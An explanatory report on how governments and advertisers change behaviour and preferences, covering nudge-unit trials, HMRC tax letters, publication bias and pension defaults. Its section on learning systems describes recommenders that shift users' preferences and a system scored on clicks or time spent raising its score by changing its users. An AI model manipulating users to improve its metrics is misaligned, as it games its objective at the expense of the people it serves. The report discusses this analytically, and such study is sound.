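# How governments and advertisers change behaviour and preferences, and why it matters for AI systems that learn from user data

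## What the behavioural change industry is, and what it means to change a preference

Behavioural change, as governments and advertisers use the term, is the deliberate effort to alter what large numbers of people do, such as whether they pay a tax bill on time, accept a vaccine or choose a particular brand of soap. The behavioural change industry consists of the government units, consultancies, advertising agencies and online platforms that do this through behavioural science or advertising. They mostly measure success by actions, such as payments, clicks and purchases. Whether people's preferences also change is a separate, harder question. It matters in practice because many AI systems infer what people want from records of what they do, and that inference can be wrong if a campaign or the system itself has changed their behaviour.

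This report treats governments and advertisers as part of one industry. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) does much the same, describing a "behavior change complex" with a commercial half, advertising, and an academic half, behavioural science. The two halves use overlapping techniques but differ in whose interest they claim to serve. A government unit will usually say that it helps people towards their own long-term goals, while an advertiser works for whoever pays.

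### How large the industry is

WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), from the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, puts global advertising revenue for 2026 at $1.3 trillion, excluding US political advertising. That is 8.9% more than the year before and the highest share of world output since 1999. The research firm WARC expects $1.34 trillion, according to invidis' *Market Research* (2026). The Japanese agency group Dentsu forecast $1.06 trillion in *Ad Spend Growth Is Projected to Slow to 5.0% in 2026*, then raised its growth rates. advertising.gr's *Dentsu* reports the new forecast of $1.16 trillion for 2027, which implies about $1.09 trillion for 2026. The highest and lowest current forecasts for 2026 differ by around $250 billion, which is more than any forecaster's estimate of a year's growth. All of them exceed $1 trillion, but a more exact figure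 depends on whose count one uses.

WPP Media expects Alphabet, Meta and Amazon to take 57.6% of all advertising revenue outside China. According to WARC figures reported by invidis, social media, search and retail media (advertising that shops sell on their own sites and apps) together account for about two thirds of world advertising spending. WARC credits their growth to targeting and measurable results. So most advertising money now goes to channels that can record what individual people do after seeing an ad.

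Many of the same companies build AI. According to WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026), a set of slides, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies building AI that had no advertising revenue in 2025. WPP Media also predicts that advertising in generative search, where a model writes the answer to a query, will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. The predicted growth is steep, and WPP Media has an interest in it happening.

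The size of the government half of the industry is measured only by counts of teams. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, dates the first government team to 2010, when the United Kingdom set up its Behavioural Insights Team. Other countries followed, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada, India and Singapore, as did the World Bank and several United Nations agencies. The OECD's *Introduction to behavioural public policy and administration* gives the latest count, which is more than 600 teams in an open database.

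Not all of those are public bodies. In about early 2023, when the database was smaller, the OECD's *Mapping the global behavioural insights community* listed over 300 institutions in 63 countries, over 200 of them inside governments. If the same share held today, about 400 of the 600 would be government teams, though that is a guess. The OECD has also published a figure of 202 teams in 58 countries, which includes only teams that answered its surveys between 2021 and 2023. Four countries (Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) supplied 39% of those teams.

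### Preferences, and the two usual ways of finding them

A preference is a person's liking for one thing over another. It differs from a choice, which is what the person picks on a given occasion. People sometimes choose things they do not much like because the alternative is sold out or they are in a hurry.

Economists have often worked around this distinction by inferring preferences from choices. If someone takes the train when a bus was also running, they infer that the person prefers the train. This is called a revealed preference, an idea that goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. The alternative is to ask people what they prefer, which yields a stated preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) criticise both methods in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can influence the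 answer. They also have limited time and knowledge and make mistakes, so their choices may not reflect their preferences.

Revealed preference has a more basic problem than occasional mistakes. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it. As an extreme example, suppose U measures how much a person likes each option. Someone who always picks the best option according to U makes the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences, −U, who always picks the worst option according to −U. Observing more of their choices cannot distinguish them. An observer has to add an assumption, such as that people mostly choose what is good for them by their own standards.

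That assumption is reasonable for much of life, but it is weakest in the situations that interest the behavioural change industry, where people act from inertia, haste or habit. Software that learns from users still relies heavily on it. Franklin and colleagues note that recommender systems, which choose the items to show each user, work mainly from past behaviour, and that platforms have largely dropped users' own ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Judging ratings this way assumes that behaviour is the right thing to predict.

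### Choice architecture, nudges and COM-B

Every choice has a setting: the order and wording of the options, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is what a person gets by doing nothing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named this setting choice architecture in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change to the choice architecture that alters behaviour without removing options or changing their price much. Moving the salad to the front of the counter is a nudge, but a tax on chips isn't, because it raises their price.

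The terms "boost" and "sludge" often come up alongside "nudge". A boost is meant to improve people's ability to decide, for example by giving them feedback or a decision-making tool, and leaves the choice to them. Sludge is Thaler's word for influence that benefits whoever designed the setting at the expense of the person in it. It is often needless friction, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. People who design nudges and sludge use the same knowledge of how people respond to effort.

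To understand why people do or do not do something, practitioners often start from the COM-B model (capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour), which Michie, van Stralen and West published in 2011. As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, a person acts only if they feel able to do the thing, have the chance to do it, and want or need to do it more than anything else they might do at that moment. Capability can be physical or psychological. Opportunity includes time, money and place, as well as social factors such as what other people do and expect. Motivation has a reflective part, which includes beliefs and attitudes, and an automatic part, which includes desires, emotional reactions and habits.

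A man who never goes for a run may have a bad knee (capability), no free hour and no lit street (opportunity), or no desire to run (motivation). A campaign about the joys of running would be wasted on him in the first two cases. The model is useful for directing effort to the missing condition.

COM-B is too coarse for the question of preference, because its motivation category includes both what a person believes about running and whether he enjoys it, and those are different things to change.

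### Four things that can change when a choice changes

A person may start choosing differently because of a change in the available options and the effort they take, in what the person notices, in their beliefs, or in their tastes. Suppose a woman buys a coffee with cow's milk every morning, and six months later she buys it with oat milk. The café's sales record would be the same whichever of these changes caused the switch.

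**Options and effort.** Suppose a café makes oat milk the default, so a customer who wants cow's milk must ask for it. On an arbitrary scale, she rates coffee with cow's milk 6 and coffee with oat milk 5, but the effort of speaking up in a busy queue lowers the cow's milk option to 4. She therefore takes the oat milk. She still likes cow's milk as much as before, and will go back to it once the café restores the old default.

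**Attention.** She would have liked oat milk all along, but she ordered her usual half asleep and never thought of it. A sign at the till brings it to mind. Her preferences have not changed here either, and she has learned nothing new about oat milk from the sign.

**Beliefs.** She reads that oat milk has a smaller climate footprint. She already cared about the climate, and that concern now applies to her choice of milk. If she later learned that the claim was false, she would have no reason to stick with oat milk.

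**Tastes.** After some months she has come to enjoy the flavour of oat milk. If both milks cost the same and took the same effort to get, and she noticed both and knew everything about them, she would now choose oat milk, even though she would once have chosen cow's milk.

A small formula keeps the four apart. Of the drinks that come to mind, she takes the one with the highest score:

score = Σ P(s) × U(drink, s) − effort

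Here s is a way the world might be (for example, oat milk is better for the climate, or it is not). P(s) represents her beliefs, measured by how likely she thinks each s is, and U represents her tastes, measured by how much she would like that drink if s were true. Decision theorists call the sum expected utility. A new default changes the effort term. The menu determines which drinks can have a score, and her attention determines which of those she actually scores.

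Only a change in U is a change of preference in the full sense. New beliefs also change which milk she prefers, but they do so through something she already wanted, and most people would call that learning. To test whether U has changed, one can restore the original options, effort, reminders and information, and see whether she still makes the new choice.

The test is imperfect because a sign can both remind and inform, and because habit can look like a new taste from outside. A woman who orders oat milk without thinking will keep ordering it for a while after the café removes every prompt. Habit is best treated as a matter of attention until someone makes her stop and compare. If she still picks oat milk then, and no new belief explains the choice, her taste has probably changed.

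Franklin and colleagues define a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, including habits, emotional reactions and goals. This definition makes it much easier to find that an intervention has changed preferences, because nearly anything that motivates a person counts, but it also makes the claim weaker. A reader who hears that an app "changes users' preferences" therefore needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

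### When behaviour comes first

Changing what people do can also change what they like, which complicates much of this subject. The woman in the coffee example may have started drinking oat milk because it was the default and ended up liking it. In that case, a change in effort changed her behaviour, and the behaviour then changed her taste.

Franklin and colleagues build their framework around this loop. Its four parts are choice architecture (which here includes COM-B's "opportunity"), capability, behaviour and preference. Preference shapes behaviour, and behaviour shapes preference in return. Capability affects preference because people tend to like what they find easy. Practice builds capability, so a person who keeps playing the guitar may come to enjoy it partly because they get better at it. Choice architecture affects the other three parts, and people's behaviour changes the setting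 in which they next choose.

Franklin and colleagues call their framework preliminary. It proposes which things affect which, but not how strongly, and some of its links are better supported than others. To support the claim that behaviour affects preference, they cite a body of psychological research, including Dan Ariely and Michael Norton's article "How actions create – not just reveal – preferences". For the claim that choice architecture affects preference, they argue partly that the environment must influence the mental states involved, given how those states are defined. A definition cannot establish how often a new default changes anyone's preferences, which requires evidence from each case.

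Even in outline, the loop is a problem for a common defence of nudging, which is that a nudge only influences behaviour, leaves all the options open and helps people towards goals they already have. If repeated behaviour can produce new likings, a nudge that at first respects people's goals may end up changing those goals. That may not be objectionable, since people's tastes change all the time and mostly nobody minds.

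Franklin and colleagues use meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences, to say when people should mind having their preferences changed. A smoker may wish she did not enjoy cigarettes, and someone who notices a prejudice in himself may want to be rid of it. A change seems helpful when it brings a person's preferences closer to the ones she wants to have. Franklin and colleagues also consider preferences about how the change happens. A person might be content to come to love opera through lessons but object if someone used subliminal messages to produce the same result, because she could then not understand why she has the taste. Such preferences are relevant to manipulation, whose definition lawyers and philosophers still dispute.

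Meta-preferences do not always settle which preferences should count. People disagree about whether their truest wants are the ones they have on calm reflection or the ones they feel in the moment, and that disagreement is itself about meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference.

In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg ran an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been switched. Participants gave their views in a survey, and the experimenters secretly altered the recorded answers before showing them to the participants. According to Ashton and Franklin, participants often changed their views to match the altered answers.

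In terms of the four-way division, the experimenters changed only a belief, namely what participants thought they had said earlier, and the participants' expressed opinions changed to match. The experimenters did not alter the options or argue about the issues. The result is evidence against treating survey answers as a measure of fixed preferences. It is weaker evidence that a lasting preference changed. Some participants may have had no firm view for the false record to replace, and agreeing with a sheet of paper in front of an experimenter does not show that a person will want something different next month.

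### Systems that learn preferences and change them

Ashton and Franklin apply the loop to software and claim that "by learning preferences, the AI is changing preferences." They argue that a system learns what a user seems to like and adjusts what it shows, which influences what the user does, and that this behaviour in turn influences what the user likes. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommendation algorithm can learn to modify its users.

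A system that learns from user data can change people's behaviour or preferences by acting on what it has learned, not through the learning itself. A system that recorded clicks and never acted on them would leave its users unchanged. Almost every commercial system learns in order to act, so the distinction matters little in practice, but it does show that the place to look for the effect is the system's actions.

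In one of their examples, nobody has to intend the change. A recommender shows popular items more often, so people choose them more often, and those choices go back into the data as evidence of popularity. People may also come to like these items more, because they tend to warm to what they see repeatedly. The designers then train and test the system on behaviour it has already influenced.

The abstract of *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), by Ashton and Franklin, explains why manipulation makes a system's performance hard to judge. If a system's predictions get better over a year, it may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed for reasons of their own, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin's slides call it impossible to know whether a system is doing a good job or has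 altered its users until it appears to be. That claim is too strong, because a platform can withhold the system from a randomly chosen group and later compare the two groups' tastes under equal conditions. However, most systems learn from logs of ordinary use, which do not contain that comparison.

The behavioural change industry matters for AI systems that learn from user data in three ways. First, the training data includes behaviour that campaigns have already shifted, so a system that treats behaviour as preference learns the campaigns' effects along with what people want. Second, a system can learn the industry's methods from writing about persuasion and from records of which messages worked on whom. Third, a system scored on clicks, purchases or time spent can raise its score by changing its users as well as by serving them.

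## Tax letters and the trial record of government nudge units

The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, unofficially called the Nudge Unit, began in 2010 as seven people in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government. In a 2014 press release, *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture*, the government announced that the team would become a company owned jointly by the government, the innovation charity Nesta and the team's employees, and would sell its services abroad. Nesta supplied about £1.9 million in financing and services, according to The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering ‘Nudge Unit’ for £2m*, and government departments began to pay for advice they had previously received free.

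Nesta bought the remaining 70% of the shares in the Behavioural Insights Team in December 2021. The team reported a price of £15.4 million, of which the Cabinet Office received £6.6 million. Ravi Gurumurthy, Nesta's chief executive, wrote at the time that the team had over 250 staff and an annual turnover of more than £20 million, and had run more than 700 randomised trials. Nesta expected the purchase to help with its ten-year aims, which include halving obesity rates and cutting household carbon emissions by 28%.

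The team is now a consultancy with clients in and outside government. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Behavioural Insights Team*, a directory entry last modified in January 2026, lists more than 220 staff and seven offices. The team's clients have included Meta, and Michael Hallsworth, who led the tax study described below, writes that the team used deliberative methods with Meta to inform how companies design digital environments. He also expects artificial intelligence to put "a behavioural scientist in your pocket".

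### The late-payment letters

The team's method is to define the outcome, study the context, build several versions of an intervention, and test them against each other in a randomised trial. David Halpern, the psychologist who led the team from its start, has called this habit of testing variants the team's greatest legacy.

The best-known example is a set of reminder letters from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports two trials of these letters, in 2011 and 2012, with more than 200,000 people in total.

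The researchers measured whether a person who owed tax made a payment within 23 days, because HMRC's next letter could arrive after that and affect the comparison. Everyone in the trials had already declared their income, so the trials concern late payment, not tax evasion. This makes the outcome easy to measure, because HMRC knows what each person owes and its records show whether they have started to pay.

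Employers deduct most UK income tax from wages. About ten million people, many of them self-employed, file their own tax returns instead, and most of them must pay by 31 January and 31 July each year. If someone misses a deadline, HMRC sends letters, then telephones, and finally sends an officer who can seize their goods. About nine in ten people pay on time, and some of the rest may not realise they are in a small minority.

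The standard letter was 104 words long. For the 2011 trial, the team wrote five versions that added one or two sentences near the top. The longest was 133 words. In the version that worked best, HMRC wrote that nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time and told recipients that they were "currently in the very small minority of people who have not paid us yet".

The trial included 101,471 people who had missed the July 2011 deadline and owed between £400 and £100,000. HMRC divided them between the six letters using ranges of their taxpayer reference numbers, which a computer had generated at random. The recipients did not know that other versions existed.

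The results for the 2011 trial are below. The top row is the share of people who had made a payment after the standard letter, and the other rows are differences from that share in percentage points.

| Sentence added | After 23 days | After 48 days | After 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard letter) | 35.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
| Nine out of ten people pay on time | +1.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time | +2.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
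| The UK sentence, plus the "very small minority" sentence | +3.8 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Paying tax means we all gain from public services | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Not paying tax means we all lose out on public services | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Hallsworth and colleagues usually give the effect of the minority letter as 5.1 percentage points, after adjusting for age, sex and size of debt. The adjustment hardly changed the other four estimates, so the unadjusted figure of 3.8 points is safer. They used the unadjusted figure to calculate the letter's financial effect.

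The researchers estimate that, within the 23 days, the five messages together brought in £4.9 million that would otherwise have arrived later or not at all. The minority letter accounts for £1.8 million of that, and they calculate that HMRC would have gained £10.9 million by sending it to the whole sample. They reached these figures by multiplying each effect by the total debt in its group rather than by counting the money received, which treats every extra payer as having cleared an average debt. Their outcome also included people who had only started to pay, so the true sums may be lower. They call the money "accelerated" revenue because most people who got the standard letter also paid within ten weeks.

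Receiving a letter affected payment more than the letter's wording did. HMRC posted the letters over several days, so some people received theirs before others. Eight days after the first posting, 9.6% of the people with an early letter had paid, against 2.5% of those still waiting. This difference of 7.1 percentage points probably underestimates the effect of a letter, because the comparison had to stop once everybody had one.

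The 2012 trial tested thirteen messages on 119,527 people, and on average they raised the share who paid within 23 days by 2.9 percentage points. The minority letter again raised payment, this time by 4.2 points. Telling people they were in the minority without giving the nine-out-of-ten figure added 4.7 points. The largest effect, 5.0 points, came from telling people that most of their neighbours pay on time and that most people with a similar debt had already paid. Statements about what others *do* added an average of 1.4 points more than statements about what others think people *should* do. A warning that HMRC was charging interest added 3.9 points and a list of ways to pay added 3.2, though neither had any moral content. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that the 2012 messages brought forward £9.3 million in payments.

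### What a tax letter changes

A tax letter can change attention, beliefs and effort. Nothing in the two trials suggests that it changes tastes.

A reminder draws attention to the bill, at least for people who had forgotten it. The list of ways to pay reduces the effort of working out how to pay. The warning about interest gives people a new belief about what delay costs, or reminds them of what they already knew.

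The sentences about other taxpayers are harder to classify. Hallsworth and colleagues think they raise the "moral cost" of not paying, meaning the guilt a person feels at being out of step with others. The sentences can do this without changing what people want. In the earlier formula, a man who dislikes being the odd one out already has that dislike in U, his tastes. The letter raises P(s), his estimate of how likely it is that nearly everyone else has paid, so his existing dislike now leads him to pay.

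Alternatively, the minority letter may have frightened people, because a tax authority that singles somebody out may seem to be watching him closely. Hallsworth and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment, where participants found the minority letter more threatening than the letter with only the UK sentence. This is weak evidence, because participants did not think the minority letter made detection more likely or punishment more severe. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, by Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues, adds some support. It reports a large field experiment in which messages about monitoring and enforcement raised compliance most. Fear of being caught is also a belief, so both explanations lead to the same answer about tastes.

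The timing also fits this reading. By day 70 the gap between the minority letter and the standard letter had shrunk to one point, because the people who got the standard letter had nearly caught up. In 2012, the most effective messages brought payment forward by two to three days on average. That effect was small compared with a more stable difference between people. Those who had been late in either of the two previous years tended to pay 21 days later than those who had not.

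HMRC could have tested whether the letters made people more willing to pay tax by sending everyone the standard letter the following year and comparing the groups. Hallsworth and colleagues report no such comparison. Software that inferred willingness to pay tax from payment dates would rate the minority-letter group as more willing than the rest, although its members were chosen at random.

Telling people what other taxpayers do does not work everywhere either. Hallsworth and colleagues cite an Austrian trial with people who had not paid for a television licence. Sending any letter had a similar effect to HMRC's letters, but appeals to morality and to other people's behaviour added nothing. In a trial of local tax letters in central London, simpler wording raised the share of people paying by four percentage points, while a sentence about what others do had no effect at first and lowered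 payment when the council later sent it to all households. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) count up to 71 tax interventions and about a thousand estimates, and warn that the findings sometimes conflict. A single famous trial is therefore a poor guide to what nudges usually achieve.

### The complete record of two nudge units

The best evidence of a nudge's usual effect is a full list of the trials a unit ran, including the failures. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses such a list from two units in the United States: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office, which then worked mainly with cities. The two units ran 165 trials between 2015 and July 2019, and 87% of these had never appeared in a research paper.

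DellaVigna and Linos kept the trials that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccine or paid a fine. They left out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects but had almost never been tried by the units. That left 126 trials of 243 nudges, with over 23 million people. Most of the nudges were changes to letters and emails, such as simpler wording, reminders and comparisons with other people. For comparison, they applied the same rules to the trials in two earlier reviews of academic research, which left 26 trials of 74 nudges, with about 505,000 people.

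In the academic trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% to 34.7%. In the nudge units' trials, it raised the share by 1.4 points, from 17.2% to 18.6%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the units' effect, but the effect is about a sixth of the size found in the academic trials.

Much of the gap comes from how researchers and journals choose what to publish. The academic trials had less statistical power, which is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. The typical academic nudge had 484 people in its group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of at least 6.3 percentage points. The units' typical nudge had 10,006 people, enough for the same chance of detecting an effect of at least 0.8 points.

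The results of small trials scatter widely on both sides of the truth, but an average of all of them would be about right. That average becomes biased upward when journals publish only the impressive results. A trial's 80% threshold is about 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), so the typical academic trial has a standard error of about 2.25 points. A result usually counts as statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means 4.4 points. If a nudge truly adds 1.4 points, the trial can reach significance only when chance error adds at least 3 more. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate from trials of this size will be at least 4.4 points, however small the real effect.

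The academic sample shows clear signs of this kind of selection. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant result in each paper and divided it by its standard error. They found more than four times as many papers with a value just above the cut-off, between 1.96 and 2.96, as just below it, between 0.96 and 1.96. Without selection there would be no reason for such a jump, and the units' own trials have none. Journals are only partly responsible, since many researchers never write up a trial that found no significant effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that such a trial has about a one in ten chance of being published.

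When DellaVigna and Linos correct for publication bias, the average effect in academic trials falls from 8.7 points to 3.2. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so it is compatible with the nudge units' average of 1.4. The few academic trials with high statistical power also found effects of around one point. DellaVigna and Linos conclude that publication bias, made worse by low power, can account for the whole gap between the academic trials and the nudge units.

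More of the academic nudges also took place face to face or rearranged the options, while the units mostly sent letters and emails, worked under tighter institutional constraints and measured outcomes over longer periods. Such differences explain about two thirds of the gap if one ignores statistical power. Publication bias could account for more than the remaining third, because the two explanations overlap. Face-to-face trials are usually small, and selective publication distorts small trials most. Whether academics took part made no difference. The federal unit's trials had an average effect of 1.0 point with or without direct academic involvement, and the North American office, which designed its trials without academics, averaged 1.7.

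DellaVigna and Linos asked people who hadn't seen the results to guess the units' average effect. The median guess was 4 percentage points. People who worked on nudges for a living came much closer, with a median guess of 1.95. Anyone who had learned about nudges mainly from journals would have expected too large an effect, and the same would apply to any system that learned about persuasion from published papers.

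The UK tax letters look less unusual beside this record. The average message added 2.2 points in 2011 and 2.9 in 2012, somewhat above the American average. The minority letter added 3.8 points, the best result out of five.

### How to read "no evidence for nudging"

A dispute in 2022 made the evidence for nudging look weaker than the units' record suggests. Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies' results. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Later that year Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues replied with "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", which reanalysed the same data using a method that corrects for missing studies. The average fell to 0.04, with a margin of error that reached down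 to zero.

This result is close to DellaVigna and Linos's, though the two seem to conflict. The two government units recorded all their trials, and their rise from 17.2% to 18.6% is about 0.05 standard deviations by a common conversion formula. Maier and colleagues arrived at roughly the same effect by correcting the published literature. The main difference is that the units' estimate is more certain, because an effect of 0.05 can be distinguished from zero in trials with 23 million people but not in a literature full of small, selectively published studies.

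The reply gives good reason to distrust the 0.43, but weaker reason to think that nudges do nothing. Both averages also combine very different nudges, from a changed default to a reworded leaflet, and a government choosing between them needs evidence about the specific nudges it is considering.

### Nudges measured in taxes

Whether an effect of one or two points is disappointing depends on the government's other options. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) compared nudges with taxes and subsidies in five markets, using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies. For each market, they asked how large a price change would move behaviour as much as the average nudge.

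What List and colleagues call the equivalent price change is a nudge's percentage effect on consumption divided by the price elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which people change their consumption when the price changes by 1%. Nudges cut household electricity use by 4.75% on average, and the elasticity for electricity is 0.45. Dividing 4.75 by 0.45 gives about 10.6, so the average nudge reduces electricity use as much as a price rise of roughly 11%.

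| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change | Gain per dollar of public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less | 0.45 | 10.7% tax | $2.0 |
| Water | 6.5% less | 0.38 | 17.3% price rise | $2.3 |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less | 0.49 | 28.1% tax | $20 |
| Alcohol | 19.1% less | 0.57 | 34.2% price rise | $4.4 |
| Flu vaccination | 34.8% more | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy | $62 |

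The vaccine figure would mean that the average nudge, often just a reminder, raises vaccination as much as making the vaccine free and paying people a little to have it. This is the least certain figure in the table, because only nine estimates of how vaccination responds to price were available and a few very successful nudges pull up the average effect. The median effect was 18.4%, which by the same division is equivalent to a subsidy of about 56%.

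Most of these studies come from the kind of literature in which DellaVigna and Linos found inflated effect sizes. List and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the studies of electricity, cigarettes and flu vaccines, but not in those of water or alcohol. They report that their main results hold after correcting for this bias. Even half the figure for electricity would be equivalent to a new 5% tax on it, which few politicians would want to announce.

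The last column of the table shows the monetary benefit to people for each dollar the policy costs the government. Nudges do well by this measure because a letter costs little. List and colleagues also compared how much behaviour changes per dollar, counting the tax consumers pay as the cost of a tax. Nudges changed behaviour more per dollar than price changes did in all five markets, but cost figures were available for only 44 interventions.

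The ranking changes when they compare the *total* benefit. The best possible tax on energy would produce about seven times as much welfare as the best possible nudge. Taxes or subsidies also do better than nudges for water, alcohol and flu vaccines, but not for cigarettes. Harford (2026), in *Nudge or tax?*, compares nudges to draught excluders, which may repay their cost many times over but will not warm a house as much as new windows.

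The model that List and colleagues use helps explain why taxes can do more. A person keeps buying something until one more unit is worth p − b to her, where p is the price and b is her mistake, expressed in money. For example, if she overlooks some of the cost of using electricity, b is positive and she uses too much. Each unit also does harm e to other people, such as through pollution. If a unit costs c to produce, the outcome is best for everyone if she stops when one more unit is worth c + e to her.

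A perfect nudge removes the mistake, so b becomes zero. With no tax, the price is c, and she stops buying when one more unit is worth c to her. She still ignores the harm to others, e. If the government uses a tax t instead, the price rises to c + t, and she stops when one more unit is worth c + t − b. Setting t equal to b + e makes her stop at c + e, which is the right place. So a tax can deal with both the mistake and the harm, while this kind of nudge deals only with the mistake. But everyone pays the same tax rate, so the tax reduces buying too much among people who make no mistake and too little among people whose mistakes are large.

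This welfare calculation assumes that what people choose after a nudge is what they really wanted. List and colleagues cannot observe b, so they infer it from the response to the nudge. If a nudge cuts electricity use as much as a 10.7% price rise would, they infer that people had been undervaluing the cost of electricity by 10.7% of its price. The assumption is plausible for a reminder about a flu jab, but much less so for a message that works through embarrassment, like the minority letter, since people may respond to the embarrassment without having made any mistake.

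To address this problem, they repeat their calculations under a range of other assumptions, including results from experiments by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which found that nudges on average correct only a fraction of people's mistakes. The size of the benefits changes, but they could construct a case that reversed the ranking of nudges and price changes in only one of the five markets. The conclusion that taxes usually do more in total is therefore firmer than any of the dollar figures.

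### Whether nudges get in the way of larger reforms

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein are behavioural scientists who had both worked on nudges, and Chater was an academic affiliate of the Behavioural Insights Team. In "The i-frame and the s-frame", which appeared online in 2022, they argued that their field had relied too much on the "i-frame", the view that problems such as obesity or climate change result from individual weakness and can be fixed by helping people choose better. The "s-frame" focuses instead on the system of laws, taxes and institutions in which people choose. They think i-frame work has produced small effects and has drawn attention and political effort away from systemic reform. They add that companies with something to lose from regulation have encouraged this, as when the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

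It is now fairly well established that nudges have small effects. The claim that they displace larger reforms is harder to support, but the argument against nudges depends on it, because a small improvement that costs nothing is still worth having if the larger reform was never going to happen or will happen anyway.

There is some experimental evidence for displacement. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. This effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. People were judging hypothetical policies, so the results are only weak evidence of what a finance ministry would do. They do suggest that the danger comes partly from overselling nudges, and the inflated numbers in academic journals would have made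 the overselling worse.

List and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They write that the concern is "warranted in several markets", since a government that picks a nudge instead of a tax can give up large benefits. Their data cannot show how often governments do this.

Harford, who has long preferred taxes, now thinks the choice depends on what the government lacks. A government short of money should look for clever nudges, while one short of political capital or parliamentary time should use it for a few large reforms and delegate small improvements to officials. He also points out that higher energy taxes may not be politically possible, since one of Andy Burnham's first announcements as prime minister was a cut in VAT on electricity bills. Where politicians have already ruled out a tax, redesigning electricity bills has not displaced it.

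Governments can also combine price changes with nudges, for instance by making a vaccine free and sending reminders, but it is uncertain how much the second policy would add. List and colleagues found 21 cases, all in energy or cigarettes, in which they could compare responses to a nudge and to a price. In energy, consumers who responded more to prices also responded more to nudges, with a correlation of 0.64. The cigarette data were too sparse to show whether the same was true there. If the same people respond to both, adding a nudge to a tax will not reach many of the people the tax has missed.

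## Automatic pension enrolment and what a choice reveals

The nudge units' average of 1.4 percentage points does not cover changes to defaults. The best-known example of such a change is in workplace pensions. Under an opt-in scheme, new employees have to fill in a form to join. Under an opt-out scheme, the employer enrols all new employees, and those who want to leave have to fill in a form. Employees can choose whether to have the pension under either scheme.

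### One firm's change of default

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance firm switched new employees from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in its 401(k) pension, an account in which employees save part of their salary for retirement. New employees who did nothing now paid in 3% of their salary. Both before and after the switch, the firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee paid in, up to 6% of salary.

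Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many more employees took part under automatic enrolment. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, used data from the same firm, where 49.1% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. Employees who joined the firm before the switch to opt-out were similar in pay, age and other recorded characteristics to those who joined after it, so the default is the most likely explanation for the gap. Comparisons of employees at the same length of service usually show a wider gap, with opt-in enrolment at about 37%.

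Many of the new savers also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier recruits had chosen them. This inertia cost them employer contributions, because the firm adds 1.5% of salary when an employee pays in 3%, but 3% when an employee pays in 6%. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from Madrian and Shea that after a few years automatic enrolment might even lower total savings, compared with a scheme that made employees decide for themselves. The warning came from simulations in an early version of their paper.

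### Britain's national scheme

Since 2012 Britain has used opt-out pension enrolment for most of its workforce. Employers must enrol employees who are between 22 and State Pension age and earn over £10,000 a year. The share of eligible private-sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment*. Across the public and private sectors, 22.6 million eligible employees, or 90%, were saving in 2025, according to the latest government figures, reported in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*.

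A rise over thirteen years could have several causes, but the earnings threshold for automatic enrolment provides better evidence of the default's effect. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) shows a clear jump in participation at £10,000. Someone who earns just over that amount is unlikely to want a pension much more than someone who earns just under it.

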